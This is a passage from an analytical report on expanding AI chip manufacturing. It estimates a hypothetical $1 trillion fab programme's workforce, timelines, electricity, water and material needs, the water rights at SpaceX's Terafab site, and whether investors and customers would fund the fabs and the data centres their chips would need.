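| Permanent staff | 2,100 | 78,000 | 210,000 |
| Construction, average over three years | 9,800 | 364,000 | 984,000 |
| Construction, peak | 18,100 | 671,000 | 1.8 million |
| Experienced engineers, if a fifth of the staff | 420 | 15,500 | 42,000 |

The last row is only an illustration, because the application doesn't divide the staff by experience. Ten of the 37 fabs would be memory fabs, which are much larger and would probably need more people than the table allows.

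Exyte estimates that building a fab takes 30 million to 40 million work-hours. At 2,000 hours a year per worker, that is 5,000 to 6,700 workers over three years, half to two thirds of the Texas average. Even at this lower rate, building a hundred fabs at once would require at least half a million workers. The entire American construction industry employs about eight million people, few of whom have ever worked on a fab. McKinsey notes that the country had not built fabs on a large scale for more than 20 years, and that fabs compete with housing and other industries for electricians and other skilled workers.

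Technicians are probably easier to find, since a company can train them while the building goes up. TSMC would hire nearly 90% of its Texas staff by the end of 2029, more than a year before production. It can train them in fabs it already runs, which a newcomer doesn't have. Even before the latest round of fab projects, the Irish Times' *Chipmakers facing a crisis due to shortages of engineers and technicians* (2024) suggested that a lack of workers might become the AI industry's biggest obstacle.

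Experienced engineers are the hardest part of the workforce to expand, because people learn to raise yields by working in a fab that is trying to raise them. TSMC has nearly 20 fab projects under way and will want to keep most of its engineers. A newcomer can recruit them with higher pay, but its rivals will lose much of the output it gains, so world output will rise by less than the newcomer's does.

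A programme can ease all three shortages by building in waves. Building the 37 fabs over nine years instead of three would cut the average construction workforce from 364,000 to about 121,000, and staff from the first fabs could train those for the later ones. The wait for EUV machines would force a programme to spread out its work anyway, so labour probably won't be the main constraint.

#### A bound of 10^36 FLOP

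Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt (2025), in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, examined how far shortages of skilled people limit the growth of chip manufacturing over a decade. They conclude that expanding manufacturing alone is unlikely to provide more than 10^36 FLOP of cumulative computing capacity by 2034, which makes some scenarios of very rapid AI progress less likely. They do, however, consider a large expansion from today's production plausible.

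The bound is very loose. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so an H100 running at full speed performs about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. At that rate, 10^36 FLOP would take about 3 × 10^13 H100-years. Spreading that evenly over 2027 to 2034 would require about four trillion H100s running continuously.

Even Musk's terawatt of chips a year would fall far short of the bound. Suppose factories began production at that rate in January 2027, every chip matched the highest estimate for Nvidia's Rubin (28 trillion FLOP per second per watt), and none failed. By the end of 2034, the chips would have used 32 terawatt-years of energy and performed about 2.8 × 10^34 FLOP, less than 3% of the bound. They would have to be about 35 times as efficient to reach it. So Negele and colleagues' result can rule out some extreme forecasts of AI progress, but it can't show that a trillion-dollar programme lacks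 workers.

### Dates for the example programme

When the $1 trillion programme of January 2027 delivers depends mostly on where it builds and who runs the fabs.

In the fast case, established chipmakers build in Asia with processes they already use. Permits and design take six months, the shortest figure for Taiwan. Construction starts in July 2027 and takes 654 days, Taiwan's average, so the first fabs begin production in April 2029. Their first wafers take another 24 to 30 weeks to become finished AI processors, which ship in October or November 2029. Output then ramps up over a year and reaches its full level in late 2030.

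The middle case is based on TSMC's first Arizona fab and Epoch AI's estimate. Production begins after about four and a half years, in mid-2031, and the first AI processors ship in the second half of that year. After a two-year ramp, the factory reaches full output in the second half of 2033. A newcomer with a licensed process might meet these dates if it recruited well.

In the slow case, a newcomer develops its own process. If TSMC took seven years, the top of Wei's range, it would reach full output at the start of 2034. A newcomer might need two more years to assemble a team, which would put its first chips in 2034 and full output in 2036. Those two years are a guess, and a newcomer could fail altogether.

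All three cases assume that the programme builds its fabs in parallel and that machines arrive on time. The last column of the table keeps the first assumption but limits the programme to a quarter of ASML's output from 2027, levelling off at 110 EUV machines a year. It also keeps Patel's figure of three and a half machines per gigawatt.

| Case | First AI processors | Full output, if machines arrive on time | Annual capacity by the end of that year with a quarter of ASML's machines |
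|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Late 2029 | Late 2030 | 30 GW |
| Middle | Second half of 2031 | Second half of 2033 | 53 GW |
| Slow | 2034 | 2036 | 77 GW |

The fabs could make 74 to 105 gigawatts of chips a year if fully equipped, so in the fast and middle cases many would be ready before their lithography machines arrived. Finishing the buildings sooner would add few chips in those cases. In the slow case, the machines would arrive first and sit unused until the fabs had people who could operate them.

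The programme could get some chips earlier by upgrading existing fabs. Epoch AI estimates that this takes two years, so the upgrades would be finished by about the beginning of 2029. But chipmakers already plan to fill their spare cleanrooms and convert older production lines, so most of that output belongs in the baseline.

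## Check electricity, water and materials

Fabs need electricity to make AI chips, and the chips need far more once they are running. If a programme only builds fabs, its owner has to supply electricity for the fabs, and customers have to find it for the chips. An analyst needs to check both supplies, because customers who can't find enough electricity will stop buying chips.

### What the fabs use and what the chips use

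McKinsey estimated in 2013 that a large fab could draw up to 100 megawatts, and new fabs with many EUV machines can draw more. S&P Global Ratings estimated in 2024 that TSMC had used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2023 and might use 24% by 2030. Taiwan uses about 280 terawatt-hours a year and TSMC shipped about 12 million wafers in 2023, so each wafer took nearly 2 megawatt-hours on average. The newest logic wafers take more, and memory wafers probably take less.

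Making a gigawatt of chips takes about as much electricity as running them for 19 days. The chips require 231,000 wafers, which take about 0.46 terawatt-hours to make at 2 megawatt-hours per wafer. Running the chips around the clock uses 8.76 terawatt-hours a year.

The example programme's fabs would process 17 million to 24 million wafers a year and draw four to six gigawatts. That is about 1% of America's average load but 12% to 17% of Taiwan's. Taiwan closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025 and imports nearly all its fuel, so building there for speed could leave the programme short of electricity for the fabs themselves.

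The chips' own demand for electricity is much harder to meet. The servers alone are rated at 74 to 105 gigawatts. Patel adds 20% to 30% for cooling and losses in transmission and conversion, which gives 89 to 137 gigawatts of new demand for each year of full output. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 47 gigawatts on average, and projected 945 terawatt-hours for 2030.

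| Demand | Average gigawatts |
|---|---|
| The example programme's fabs | 4–6 |
| All data centres worldwide, 2024 | 47 |
| All data centres worldwide, 2030, as projected in 2025 | 108 |
| One year of the programme's chips | 89–137 |
| All electricity use in the US | About 490 |
| Five years of the programme's chips | 444–683 |
| One year of chips at a terawatt a year | 1,200–1,300 |
| All electricity use in the world | About 3,500 |

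The rows for chips are somewhat high, because chips rarely draw their full rated power all the time.

America builds new power plants much more slowly than this. According to the US Energy Information Administration, developers added about 53 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and planned 86 for 2026. Most of it was solar panels and batteries, which on average supply much less than their rated capacity. China added about 540 gigawatts in 2025, also mostly solar and wind. Its electricity use rose by 5% that year, or an average of about 57 gigawatts. Even in China, one year of the programme's chips would need more electricity than that entire increase.

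The programme would take years to reach that output. With a quarter of ASML's machines, it could make 30 gigawatts of chips a year by the end of 2030, which would need 36 to 39 gigawatts of new electricity supply a year. By the end of 2033 it could make 53 gigawatts of chips a year, which would need 64 to 69 gigawatts of new supply a year. At a terawatt a year, each year's chips would need about two and a half times America's average electricity load, and after five years the chips in service would need nearly twice the electricity the world now uses.

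### Whether power runs out before chips do

Satya Nadella said in November 2025 that Microsoft's problem was a shortage of power and of buildings close to it, and that the company might have chips in stock that it couldn't plug in. In Epoch AI's 2024 projection of training runs to 2030, power was also a tighter limit than chip production.

This worry stems from long waits for grid connections, transformers and gas turbines. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted nearly 2,300 gigawatts of generation and storage waiting to connect to the US grid at the end of 2024. Plants that were built had typically taken about five years from application to operation. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large transformer at 128 weeks in 2025. Only three companies make the big combined-cycle gas turbines, which recover waste heat to generate more electricity. Patel's interviewer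 recalled an estimate that their combined output is 60 gigawatts a year, only part of which would go to AI. He also relayed Musk's claim that deliveries of one turbine's blades were booked beyond 2030.

Patel accepts most of this but still thinks power will be easier to expand than chip production, because buyers have many alternatives. They can use converted aircraft engines, ship engines, diesel-type piston engines that run on gas, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. He tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-fired equipment alone, with hundreds of gigawatts of data-centre orders between them. He expects about half of the capacity added at the end of the decade to be behind the meter, meaning the data centre generates its own electricity and doesn't have to wait for the grid.

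This costs more, but AI companies can afford it. Combined-cycle plants cost about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel thinks buyers could pay as much as $3,500. The extra $2,000 per kilowatt would add $2 billion to the roughly $50 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. By his figures, doubling the price of power raises the cost of running an H100 only from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour.

Patel's other source is the grid itself, which has spare capacity except on a few very hot days. He argues that if batteries and rarely used plants covered those peaks, data centres could use 20% of a grid of about a terawatt, or 200 gigawatts, although he admits that the regulation would be difficult. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimated that the US grid could take only 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly consumption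 at peak times, and 126 gigawatts if they gave up 1%.

Either amount can be used only once. Patel expects the world to be able to make 200 gigawatts of chips a year by 2030, and making that many would add 240 to 260 gigawatts of demand every year. If America kept its current 70% share of AI data centres, it would need about 170 to 180 gigawatts of that, twice what developers planned to add in 2026. China's 540 gigawatts suggest that a country can build that fast, but nobody has shown that America can.

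Fuel would become a problem too. Gas plants with an efficiency of 50% would burn about 15% of America's gas production to supply 100 gigawatts around the clock, and each further 100 gigawatts would need as much again. Patel's argument is therefore convincing up to about 2030 but much weaker for a programme that adds 100 gigawatts a year through the 2030s.

Workers could also be scarce. At the peak of construction, about 5,000 people worked on a 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Abilene, Texas, according to figures in Patel's interview. At that rate, building 74 to 105 gigawatts of data centres a year would take roughly 310,000 to 440,000 people, and America has about 800,000 electricians. Patel calls labour a huge constraint and expects electricians' wages to double or triple. He thinks companies will get round the shortage by having factories in Asia assemble whole rows of servers, with their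 cooling and power equipment, before shipping them.

#### The evidence from 2026

The shortages of packaging, memory and logic described earlier support Patel's view. Customers who couldn't power the chips they had would be unlikely to offer to pay for SK Hynix's production lines to get more. Rising rents for H100s are weaker evidence, because a shortage of power would also raise the rent of chips already running.

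Project Jupiter, a data centre that Oracle is building in New Mexico for OpenAI, gives some support to each side. It will generate its own 2.5 gigawatts of power. According to KPBS's *Worries over water as a giant data center moves* (2026), Oracle switched from gas turbines to fuel cells, the kind of substitution Patel describes, after a newspaper reported that the project would need a million gallons of water a day. But Boise State Public Radio's *Water can flow again for construction of massive Project Jupiter data center* (2026) reports that the state's Supreme Court paused proceedings over the project's water and air permits from August until 17 September. One of the groups that lost is preparing for a long legal fight.

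On-site generation can also lead to lawsuits. In April the civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI over the gas turbines in Mississippi that power its Colossus 2 data centre, Jalopnik reports. Patel thinks developers can avoid many of these disputes by building in remote parts of Texas, where permits are easier to get.

In 2026, then, power and permits delayed particular sites, but chip supply more likely limited the total. The example programme would give customers more time to arrange power than today's data centres have. Its first chips would ship between late 2029 and 2034, so customers would have at least two and a half years to order generators, provided they believed the fabs would open on time. For Terafab's terawatt, power would probably be a tighter limit than chips. Even if Terafab had all the lithography machines it needed, the power available on Earth would fall far short.

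#### Data centres in orbit

Musk's answer is to put the chips in space, where solar panels can work almost continuously and they need no grid connection. Some of Terafab's chips are meant for this, and SpaceX's *Project Description*, filed with the state of Texas, includes a "space compute test facility" at the site.

Patel doubts that orbital data centres will matter this decade, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. About 15% of Blackwell processors need attention after installation, and some have to go back to the manufacturer, which is much harder from orbit. Testing, dismantling and launching the chips might take six months, a tenth of a five-year working life. The satellites would also need fast laser links between them, which are more expensive and less proven than the connections in a data centre.

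Above all, moving chips into orbit doesn't make more chips. It would help only once chip production had outgrown the power supply on the ground, and even then, launching enough solar panels would be daunting. Panels that turn 25% of sunlight into electricity need about three square kilometres per gigawatt, so adding a terawatt a year would mean launching about 3,000 square kilometres of them each year.

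### Materials

The programme's fabs would have capacity equal to 29% to 40% of the world's current total for memory and advanced logic, so suppliers would need to expand their output of many materials by about a third, on top of normal growth. The table lists materials roughly from hardest to easiest to replace. The times in the last column are rough because expanding an existing plant is much quicker than building a new one.

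| Material | Main sources | Recent disruption | Time to add supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | US, Qatar, Russia, Algeria | Qatar's output stopped in March 2026 | 3–5 years for a new gas-processing plant |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Japan, mostly one company | Shortage since 2025 | About 2 years |
| Photoresist | Japan | Japanese export controls on South Korea in 2019 | 2–3 years, including customers' tests |
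| Packaging substrates | Japan, Taiwan; insulating film from Japan | Tight in 2026, after a shortage in 2021–22 | 2–3 years |
| High-purity quartz | US, mostly one town | Hurricane in September 2024 | Weeks to restart a mine, years to open one |
| Neon | China, Ukraine, South Korea, others | War in Ukraine in 2022 | 1–2 years |

Chipmakers use helium to carry heat away from wafers during etching because no other inert gas conducts heat as well. Producers separate it from natural gas, so its supply depends on gas plants that companies build for other reasons. It also boils off, so ordinary shipping containers can store it for only about six weeks. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until Iranian attacks halted gas production at Ras Laffan in March 2026. TSMC still reported record results later that year, so the biggest chipmakers evidently found enough. They can outbid most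 other users, and can also recover and reuse more of what they buy.

Glass cloth was the more immediate worry for AI chips. Substrates, the boards on which packaged chips sit, contain this thin woven glass to keep them from warping as they heat up. Large AI packages need a special kind that hardly expands, and the Japanese company Nittobo makes most of it. In January 2026 Nikkei reported that Apple and others were scrambling to secure supplies. Nittobo plans to add capacity in 2027, two years before the example programme would produce its first chips even in the fast case, but it hasn't planned for demand to rise by a further third. Substrates also need an insulating film, almost all of which comes from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company.

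Photoresist has more suppliers, but nearly all the advanced kinds come from Japanese companies. A fab tunes each layer to one resist, so changing suppliers means running test wafers for months. When Japan restricted exports to South Korea in 2019, Samsung obtained some EUV resist from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium.

High-purity quartz and neon are easier to replace than their concentrated sources suggest. Spruce Pine in North Carolina supplies most of the quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon. Hurricane Helene stopped its mines in September 2024, but the largest producer began restarting within about two weeks. Crucible makers can also use synthetic quartz, which costs more. Older lithography machines use neon in their lasers. Before Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine purified about half of the chip industry's neon. Chipmakers coped with the loss through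 stockpiles, recycling and new suppliers, mainly in China and South Korea.

Except perhaps for helium, the supply of each of these materials can be expanded in the time it takes to build and fill a fab. The materials are also cheap compared with the chips. The main risk for a trillion-dollar programme is securing them too late. It would have to sign supply contracts when it ordered its machines, because a supplier such as Nittobo has little reason to build a plant without a contract for a customer whose fabs might never open.

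### Water, and Terafab's reservoir

A typical North American fab needs one million to two million gallons of water a day, according to an expert estimate reported by The Texas Tribune (2026). If that range describes fabs that process 20,000 to 40,000 wafers a month, each wafer takes about 1,500 gallons. The example programme's fabs would then use 26 billion to 36 billion gallons a year. For comparison, the Houston Advanced Research Center, a nonprofit, estimated that data centres in Texas would use about 25 billion gallons in 2025, or 0.4% of the state's water, The Texas Tribune reports. A large country has enough water for the programme, but individual sites may not have enough for their fabs.

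Water-rights records help show whether a site has enough water, as at Terafab. The storage capacity of the Gibbons Creek Reservoir was a major reason for choosing the site, according to KXXV's *SpaceX Terafab representatives answer questions at Grimes County Commissioners Court*. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) administers water rights, and its *Notice of an Amendment to a Certificate of Adjudication* says the holder may store 32,084 acre-feet in the reservoir and consume 9,740 acre-feet a year, or 8.7 million gallons a day. An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons. A second right, described by TCEQ (2023), allows up to 6,000 acre-feet a year from the Navasota River, or 5.4 million gallons a day, for industrial use at the site's former power station.

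The plant that UBS inferred from SpaceX's $55 billion would start about 120,000 wafers a month and need about six million gallons of water a day. The reservoir right alone could cover that. Terafab has reportedly discussed a million wafers a month, which would need about 50 million gallons a day. Over a year, that is nearly twice what the reservoir holds. To stay within the reservoir right, Terafab would have to use over 80% less water per wafer than a typical fab. Memory wafers may need less water than logic wafers, but the saving would probably not be enough.

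In February 2024 the water right belonged to Gibbons Tract 1, LP, which had leased water to Dow Chemical and was seeking permission to release up to the full 9,740 acre-feet a year for Dow to collect downstream. Dow and Terafab can't both consume the same water, so anyone assessing the project should find out whether SpaceX now holds the right and whether Dow's lease still applies.

The companies say they will use reservoir water instead of local groundwater and will treat and reuse wastewater on site, according to IMPO's *SpaceX Picks Texas Home for Massive, Multi-Billion-Dollar Terafab*. In August, SpaceX promised county commissioners that Terafab would not deplete local water, dry up the Navasota River or raise residents' electricity bills.

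The promise about bills depends on SpaceX generating its own electricity. Riley Trettel, who oversees energy for SpaceX, said "We're bringing our own power" at a public meeting reported by TechSpot, and described gas-fired power plants and very large batteries. At 2 megawatt-hours per wafer, making a million wafers a month would take about 2.7 gigawatts. Gas plants often use water for cooling too, so the fab and its power supply could compete for the same reservoir. The state filing lists dry coolers, which use air instead of water, along with water treatment and recycling.

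Local objections have so far been as much about secrecy as about water. In June, more than 210 residents attended the meeting where commissioners approved the project's tax break by four votes to one. Many complained that the county had told them almost nothing (KXXV, *Grimes County Commissioners approve reinvestment zone and tax break for SpaceX project*). Others saw the tax agreement as the county's only way to control what SpaceX did on private land. Neighbours also wanted to know how the project would affect their land and lives (Graves 2026, *Grimes County neighbors still searching for answers about SpaceX project*). SpaceX's representatives first answered questions before the commissioners in August, two months after the vote. By early November, a residents' group had sued the county for project records (Graves 2026, *Citizens group sues Grimes County for public records*).

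That lawsuit seeks documents and doesn't by itself stop construction. A dispute over access to water might stop it, even if the amount is small. In California, the company behind a planned AI data centre is suing the local irrigation district for access to 287 million gallons a year, according to TechSpot's *California's largest AI data center is suing for access* (2026). That is less than 0.8 million gallons a day, which is below the low estimate for a single fab.

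## Test whether investors and customers would commit the money

A chip programme needs investors to pay once for the fabs and customers to pay every year for chips and the data centres that house them. The customers' bill is several times larger and harder to fund, so an analyst needs to check more than whether somebody could raise $1 trillion.

### How $1 trillion and $7 trillion compare with current spending

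Comparisons from early 2024 are badly out of date, because chip sales have more than tripled since 2023. On 1 December 2026, World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), which collects chipmakers' sales figures, forecast that sales would rise from $796 billion in 2025 to $1.8 trillion in 2026 and $2.6 trillion in 2027 (Libnanews, *Semi-conducteurs : WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027*, 2026). In June, WSTS (2026) had forecast only $1.5 trillion for 2026.

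The table shows how many years of spending at 2026 rates it would take to reach each sum. The machine sales come from SEMI (2026) and the spending on fabs from Shanghai Metals Market's *global 300mm fab equipment spending to reach 227 billion USD by 2029*. TSMC's budget comes from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), and the cloud companies' plans come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Sales of DRAM machines stand in for memory makers' investment, although they leave out buildings.

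| Yearly flow | Forecast for 2026 | Years to reach $1 trillion | Years to reach $7 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | $1,803 billion | 0.6 | 4 |
| Capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $720–740 billion | 1.4 | 10 |
| Equipment and construction for 300 mm fabs | $197 billion | 5 | 36 |
| All chip-making machines | $166 billion | 6 | 42 |
| TSMC's capital spending | $60–64 billion | 16 | 113 |
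| DRAM machines | $39 billion | 26 | 180 |

The first row makes the $7 trillion look more manageable than it is. Memory accounts for about 79% of the rise in chip sales in 2026, and WSTS attributes part of that to higher prices. Hutcheson's *Sam Altman's $7T play to save the semiconductor industry* put the sum at around 50 times the size of the chip-making equipment industry in 2024, and it is still about 42 times. Chipmakers have far more money than in 2024, but the industry that would equip their fabs has grown much less.

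Spending the example programme's $1 trillion evenly from 2027 to 2032 would take about $167 billion a year, or 85% of what the world is spending on 300 mm fabs in 2026. TSMC would have to nearly quadruple its investment to fund this alone. The four cloud companies could pay for it with less than a quarter of their current capital spending, but they have little cash to spare. In the first nine months of 2026, they spent $496.7 billion on buildings and equipment, almost as much as the $498 billion their operations generated, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026).

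### The customers' bill

Patel puts the price of a finished data centre, including its chips, at roughly $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the example programme's customers would have to spend $3.7 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year to use its full output of 74 to 105 gigawatts. The $1 trillion for the fabs, spread over five years of output (370 to 525 gigawatts), is only $2 billion to $3 billion of the $50 billion for each gigawatt.

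No group of customers spends anything like this today. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) adds Oracle, SpaceX and the smaller cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius to the four largest, and the eight companies' investment for 2026 comes to about $970 billion, using Oracle's figure for the year to May 2027. They would need to spend four to five times as much on the programme's chips, on top of whatever they bought from other suppliers.

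The $50 billion includes large profits for chip designers and memory makers, which would shrink if chips became plentiful. But even at half the price, the programme's customers would have to spend $1.9 trillion to $2.6 trillion a year.

SpaceX's budget shows the same imbalance on a smaller scale. The company plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. That is about 17 times the announced cost of Terafab's first phase.

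OpenAI's spending plans are more modest than Altman's targets suggest. CNBC reported in February 2026 that the company had told investors to expect it to spend about $600 billion on computing in total through 2030. Altman's target of building a gigawatt a week would cost about $2.6 trillion a year. Other companies would pay most of that upfront and charge OpenAI rent, but a gigawatt rents for $10 billion to $13 billion a year, so $600 billion would rent only 46 to 60 gigawatts for a single year. OpenAI's revenue has grown since February and it may have raised its planned spending, but it would need to raise it by a very large amount to pay for Altman's target.

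### How much revenue the chips would have to bring in

The money must ultimately come from customers who pay for AI. In March 2026, Patel estimated that Anthropic would need four gigawatts for $60 billion of new yearly revenue, or $15 billion per gigawatt. He also linked the $20 billion a year that Anthropic was then earning to data centres that had cost about $50 billion, or roughly one gigawatt. So each gigawatt that serves customers brings in about $15 billion to $20 billion a year, which covers the rent and leaves something for research and profit.

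The table applies that range to the programme, first with a quarter of ASML's machines and then fully equipped. The last column assumes that chips last five years and that the fabs run at the stated rate throughout.

| Output | Cost of the data centres, per year | Yearly revenue to support one year's chips | Yearly revenue to support five years' chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 GW a year (end of 2030) | $1.5 trillion | $0.5–0.6 trillion | $2.3–3.0 trillion |
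| 53 GW a year (end of 2033) | $2.7 trillion | $0.8–1.1 trillion | $4.0–5.3 trillion |
| 74–105 GW a year (fully equipped) | $3.7–5.3 trillion | $1.1–2.1 trillion | $5.6–10.5 trillion |
| 520–740 GW a year ($7 trillion of fabs) | $26–37 trillion | $8–15 trillion | $39–74 trillion |

A fully equipped programme would eventually need annual AI revenue 40 to 80 times the reported combined total for Anthropic and OpenAI, which is about $135 billion. Reuters reported in August, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In September Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. Both figures are a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, and neither is audited.

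Cloud revenues are better documented. Amazon's AWS took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Microsoft's Azure took in $33.2 billion. Both figures come from company results, although auditors normally give a full opinion only on annual accounts. The figures include ordinary cloud services as well as AI. They also include the rent that AI companies pay, so adding them to those companies' revenues would count some money twice.

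The International Monetary Fund estimates that world economic output was about $117 trillion in 2025. The $1 trillion programme would need yearly AI revenue equal to 5% to 9% of that, and $7 trillion of fabs would need a third or more. Revenue of 5% to 9% is imaginable if AI takes over a substantial part of office work. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between March and July, and Patel's interviewer argued that a chip able to do a knowledge worker's job would pay for itself within months. Revenue of a third or more would require AI to become a large part of the economy almost as soon as the fabs opened.

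Another difficulty is that current prices reflect a shortage the programme would help to end. Patel says some AI companies have agreed to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for an H100 that costs $1.40 an hour to own and run. If buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted, he says, an H100 would be worth about $1 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027, because newer chips do the same work for less. An investor who values the programme's chips at today's rents is therefore assuming that the extra chips won't bring rents down.

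### Why chipmakers build less than their customers want

A fab can run for decades, but the orders that justify it rarely cover more than a few years. If AI demand falls, customers can stop ordering, but the manufacturer still owns the fab. Manufacturers also get less of the reward than chip designers do. By the interviewer's figures, TSMC invested about $100 billion in all its fabs over three years, while Nvidia, which used a small part of that capacity, was earning at a rate of $160 billion a year.

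Memory makers have the most recent reason to be careful, because they lost money in 2023. They built hardly any new fabs for several years. Patel says it was already clear in 2024 that new AI models would need far more memory, but prices took about a year to rise, and the makers waited another three to six months to start building. Little of the new fab space will be ready before late 2027 or 2028.

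Demand forecasts also shrink at each step up the supply chain. Patel says OpenAI and Anthropic know how much computing power they want, but Nvidia plans for somewhat less, and its suppliers plan for less again, sometimes half. If AI companies wanted 100 gigawatts, and the chip designer, the chipmaker and the machine maker each planned for 80% of what its customer planned for, the machine maker would plan for only about 51 gigawatts.

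Some of this discounting is sensible, because customers in a shortage often order more than they need in the hope of getting enough, then cancel the excess once supply improves. TSMC reduces this risk by favouring steadier business. According to Patel, it would rather make Amazon's ordinary server processors than Amazon's AI chips, because it expects demand for the server processors to grow more slowly but more reliably.

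TSMC has nevertheless become much bolder. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that the company has nearly 25 projects under way, including 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan, and that C. C. Wei said in October that it did not intend to leave business to others. TSMC used to have only four or five new fab buildings under construction at once, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. In October it also left its 2026 budget unchanged while raising its sales forecast, but this is little evidence of caution because only eleven weeks of the year remained. Analysts expect it to invest $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027, far more than in 2026 but well short of the example programme's $167 billion a year.

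### What persuades them to build more

Customers can take on part of the risk by placing orders they cannot cancel. Nvidia did this well before Google and Amazon did, in some cases perhaps with deposits, and SemiAnalysis expects it to have more than 70% of TSMC's 3 nm capacity by 2027. Patel says that Google was late in going back to TSMC for more of its own AI chips, and that TSMC could offer only 5% to 10% more for 2026.

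Fitzgerald reports that at the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion in other obligations and leases that had not yet begun. These commitments cover energy and data centres as well as chips. Many in the industry think long contracts for processors and memory are keeping the market stable, according to Báo Mới's *Thị trường chip toàn cầu dự báo đạt quy mô gần 2.600* (2026).

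A long contract secures revenue only if the customer can pay. Patel recalls that in late 2025 some suppliers refused to sign with OpenAI for about four months because they doubted it could pay, and that shares in Oracle and CoreWeave fell for the same reason. The doubts faded once OpenAI had raised more money.

Customers can also pay for the plant itself, as some have reportedly offered to do for SK Hynix. Intel, TSMC and Samsung set a good precedent in 2012, when they together bought 23% of the lithography company ASML and contributed €1.38 billion to its research, partly to speed up EUV. Patel suggests a more speculative version, in which an investor pays ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten machines two years later, then sells that right to a desperate chipmaker. He doubts ASML would agree, though the offer might convince the company that demand was real.

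Governments can help, mostly by making fabs cheaper to build. TSMC's American grant covers up to a tenth of the investment it supports. The US tax credit is worth more, at 35% of qualifying spending on chip plants. But under the 2025 version of the law, companies had to begin construction before the end of 2026, so the example programme would miss the deadline by a day unless Congress extended it. The deadline may partly explain why Terafab's construction window opened on 1 December. Neither grants nor tax credits pay for the data centres, which make up most of what customers would have to spend.

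### Would investors go in steps or all at once?

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the returns on an enormous expansion are too uncertain for investors to commit to it all at once. Investors would instead scale up by perhaps ten times, see what the new computing power earned, and then decide whether to continue. Each tenfold increase would also take about a year longer than the last, because it would need larger data centres and eventually new fabs. Epoch AI expected these delays to push a trillion-dollar cluster back from around 2030, the date given by simple extrapolation, to about 2035.

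Some economic models reach a very different conclusion. GATE, which Epoch AI also published in 2025, assumes that investment in computing power lets AI do a growing share of the economy's tasks, which raises output and pays for more investment. It calculates that people would be best off over time if about $25 trillion were invested straight away, a result that Epoch AI itself calls dubious. The figure is so high because automating most work would be worth many trillions of dollars a year, so even a short delay is expensive. GATE also doesn't explicitly include the time it takes to build fabs and data centres.

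Suppose, for example, that demand for AI has a 40% chance of being strong, and that a $1 trillion programme would return $4 trillion if it is and nothing otherwise. Investing everything at once has an expected profit of $0.6 trillion. If investors instead spend the first $100 billion and continue only if demand is strong, the expected profit rises to $1.14 trillion, because they lose only $100 billion if demand is weak. Waiting is then better unless the delay would cost more than $1.35 trillion if demand is strong. So the two views differ largely on how much a delay would cost and how much investors would learn from a first step.

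Spending in 2025 and 2026 fits Epoch AI's account better, but only in part. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four cloud companies' capital spending rose from about $250 billion in 2024 to $730 billion in 2026, or 1.7 times a year. The companies raised their plans from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, then slightly lowered the top of that range in October. They seem to be investing step by step and reviewing their plans often. Even the eight companies' $970 billion is only about 4% of GATE's $25 trillion. This makes GATE a poor guide to what investors will do, but doesn't refute it, because GATE calculates what investment should be.

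However, the companies have taken each new step before the last one paid off. Much of the 2026 spending went on deposits for turbines and on data centres that will open in later years. OpenAI's computing power roughly tripled in 2025, and Patel expected it to triple again in 2026 before doubling in 2027. If he is right, the slowdown Epoch AI predicted is only now beginning.

Investors appear to want returns. Alphabet lost about $500 billion of market value in one day in October, even though it had doubled its cloud revenue. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that 52% of fund managers in Bank of America's November survey expected at least one large cloud company to cut its capital spending within six months, and that only 16% wanted companies in general to invest more. AI buyers were more confident. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology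 executives at large American companies between May and July, and none planned to cut their AI budget.

Large cloud companies will probably still increase their spending in 2027, but they will borrow a larger share of the money. Bank of America estimates that they could spend as much as $1.16 trillion, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). They are unlikely to pay for $1 trillion of fabs as well, unless they see the fabs as the only way to get chips. A programme built in stages, each backed by orders, would have a much better chance of being funded.

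### Evidence that a proposal has its money

The table separates evidence that binds someone to pay from evidence that only looks as though it does.

| What to check | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the fabs | Shares sold or loans drawn for this project | A total in an announcement or tax filing |
| Orders for the chips | Contracts that oblige customers to pay even if they don't take the chips | Letters of intent and demand forecasts |
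| Customers' ability to pay | Cash from operations that covers the contracts | Financing guaranteed by the companies selling the chips |
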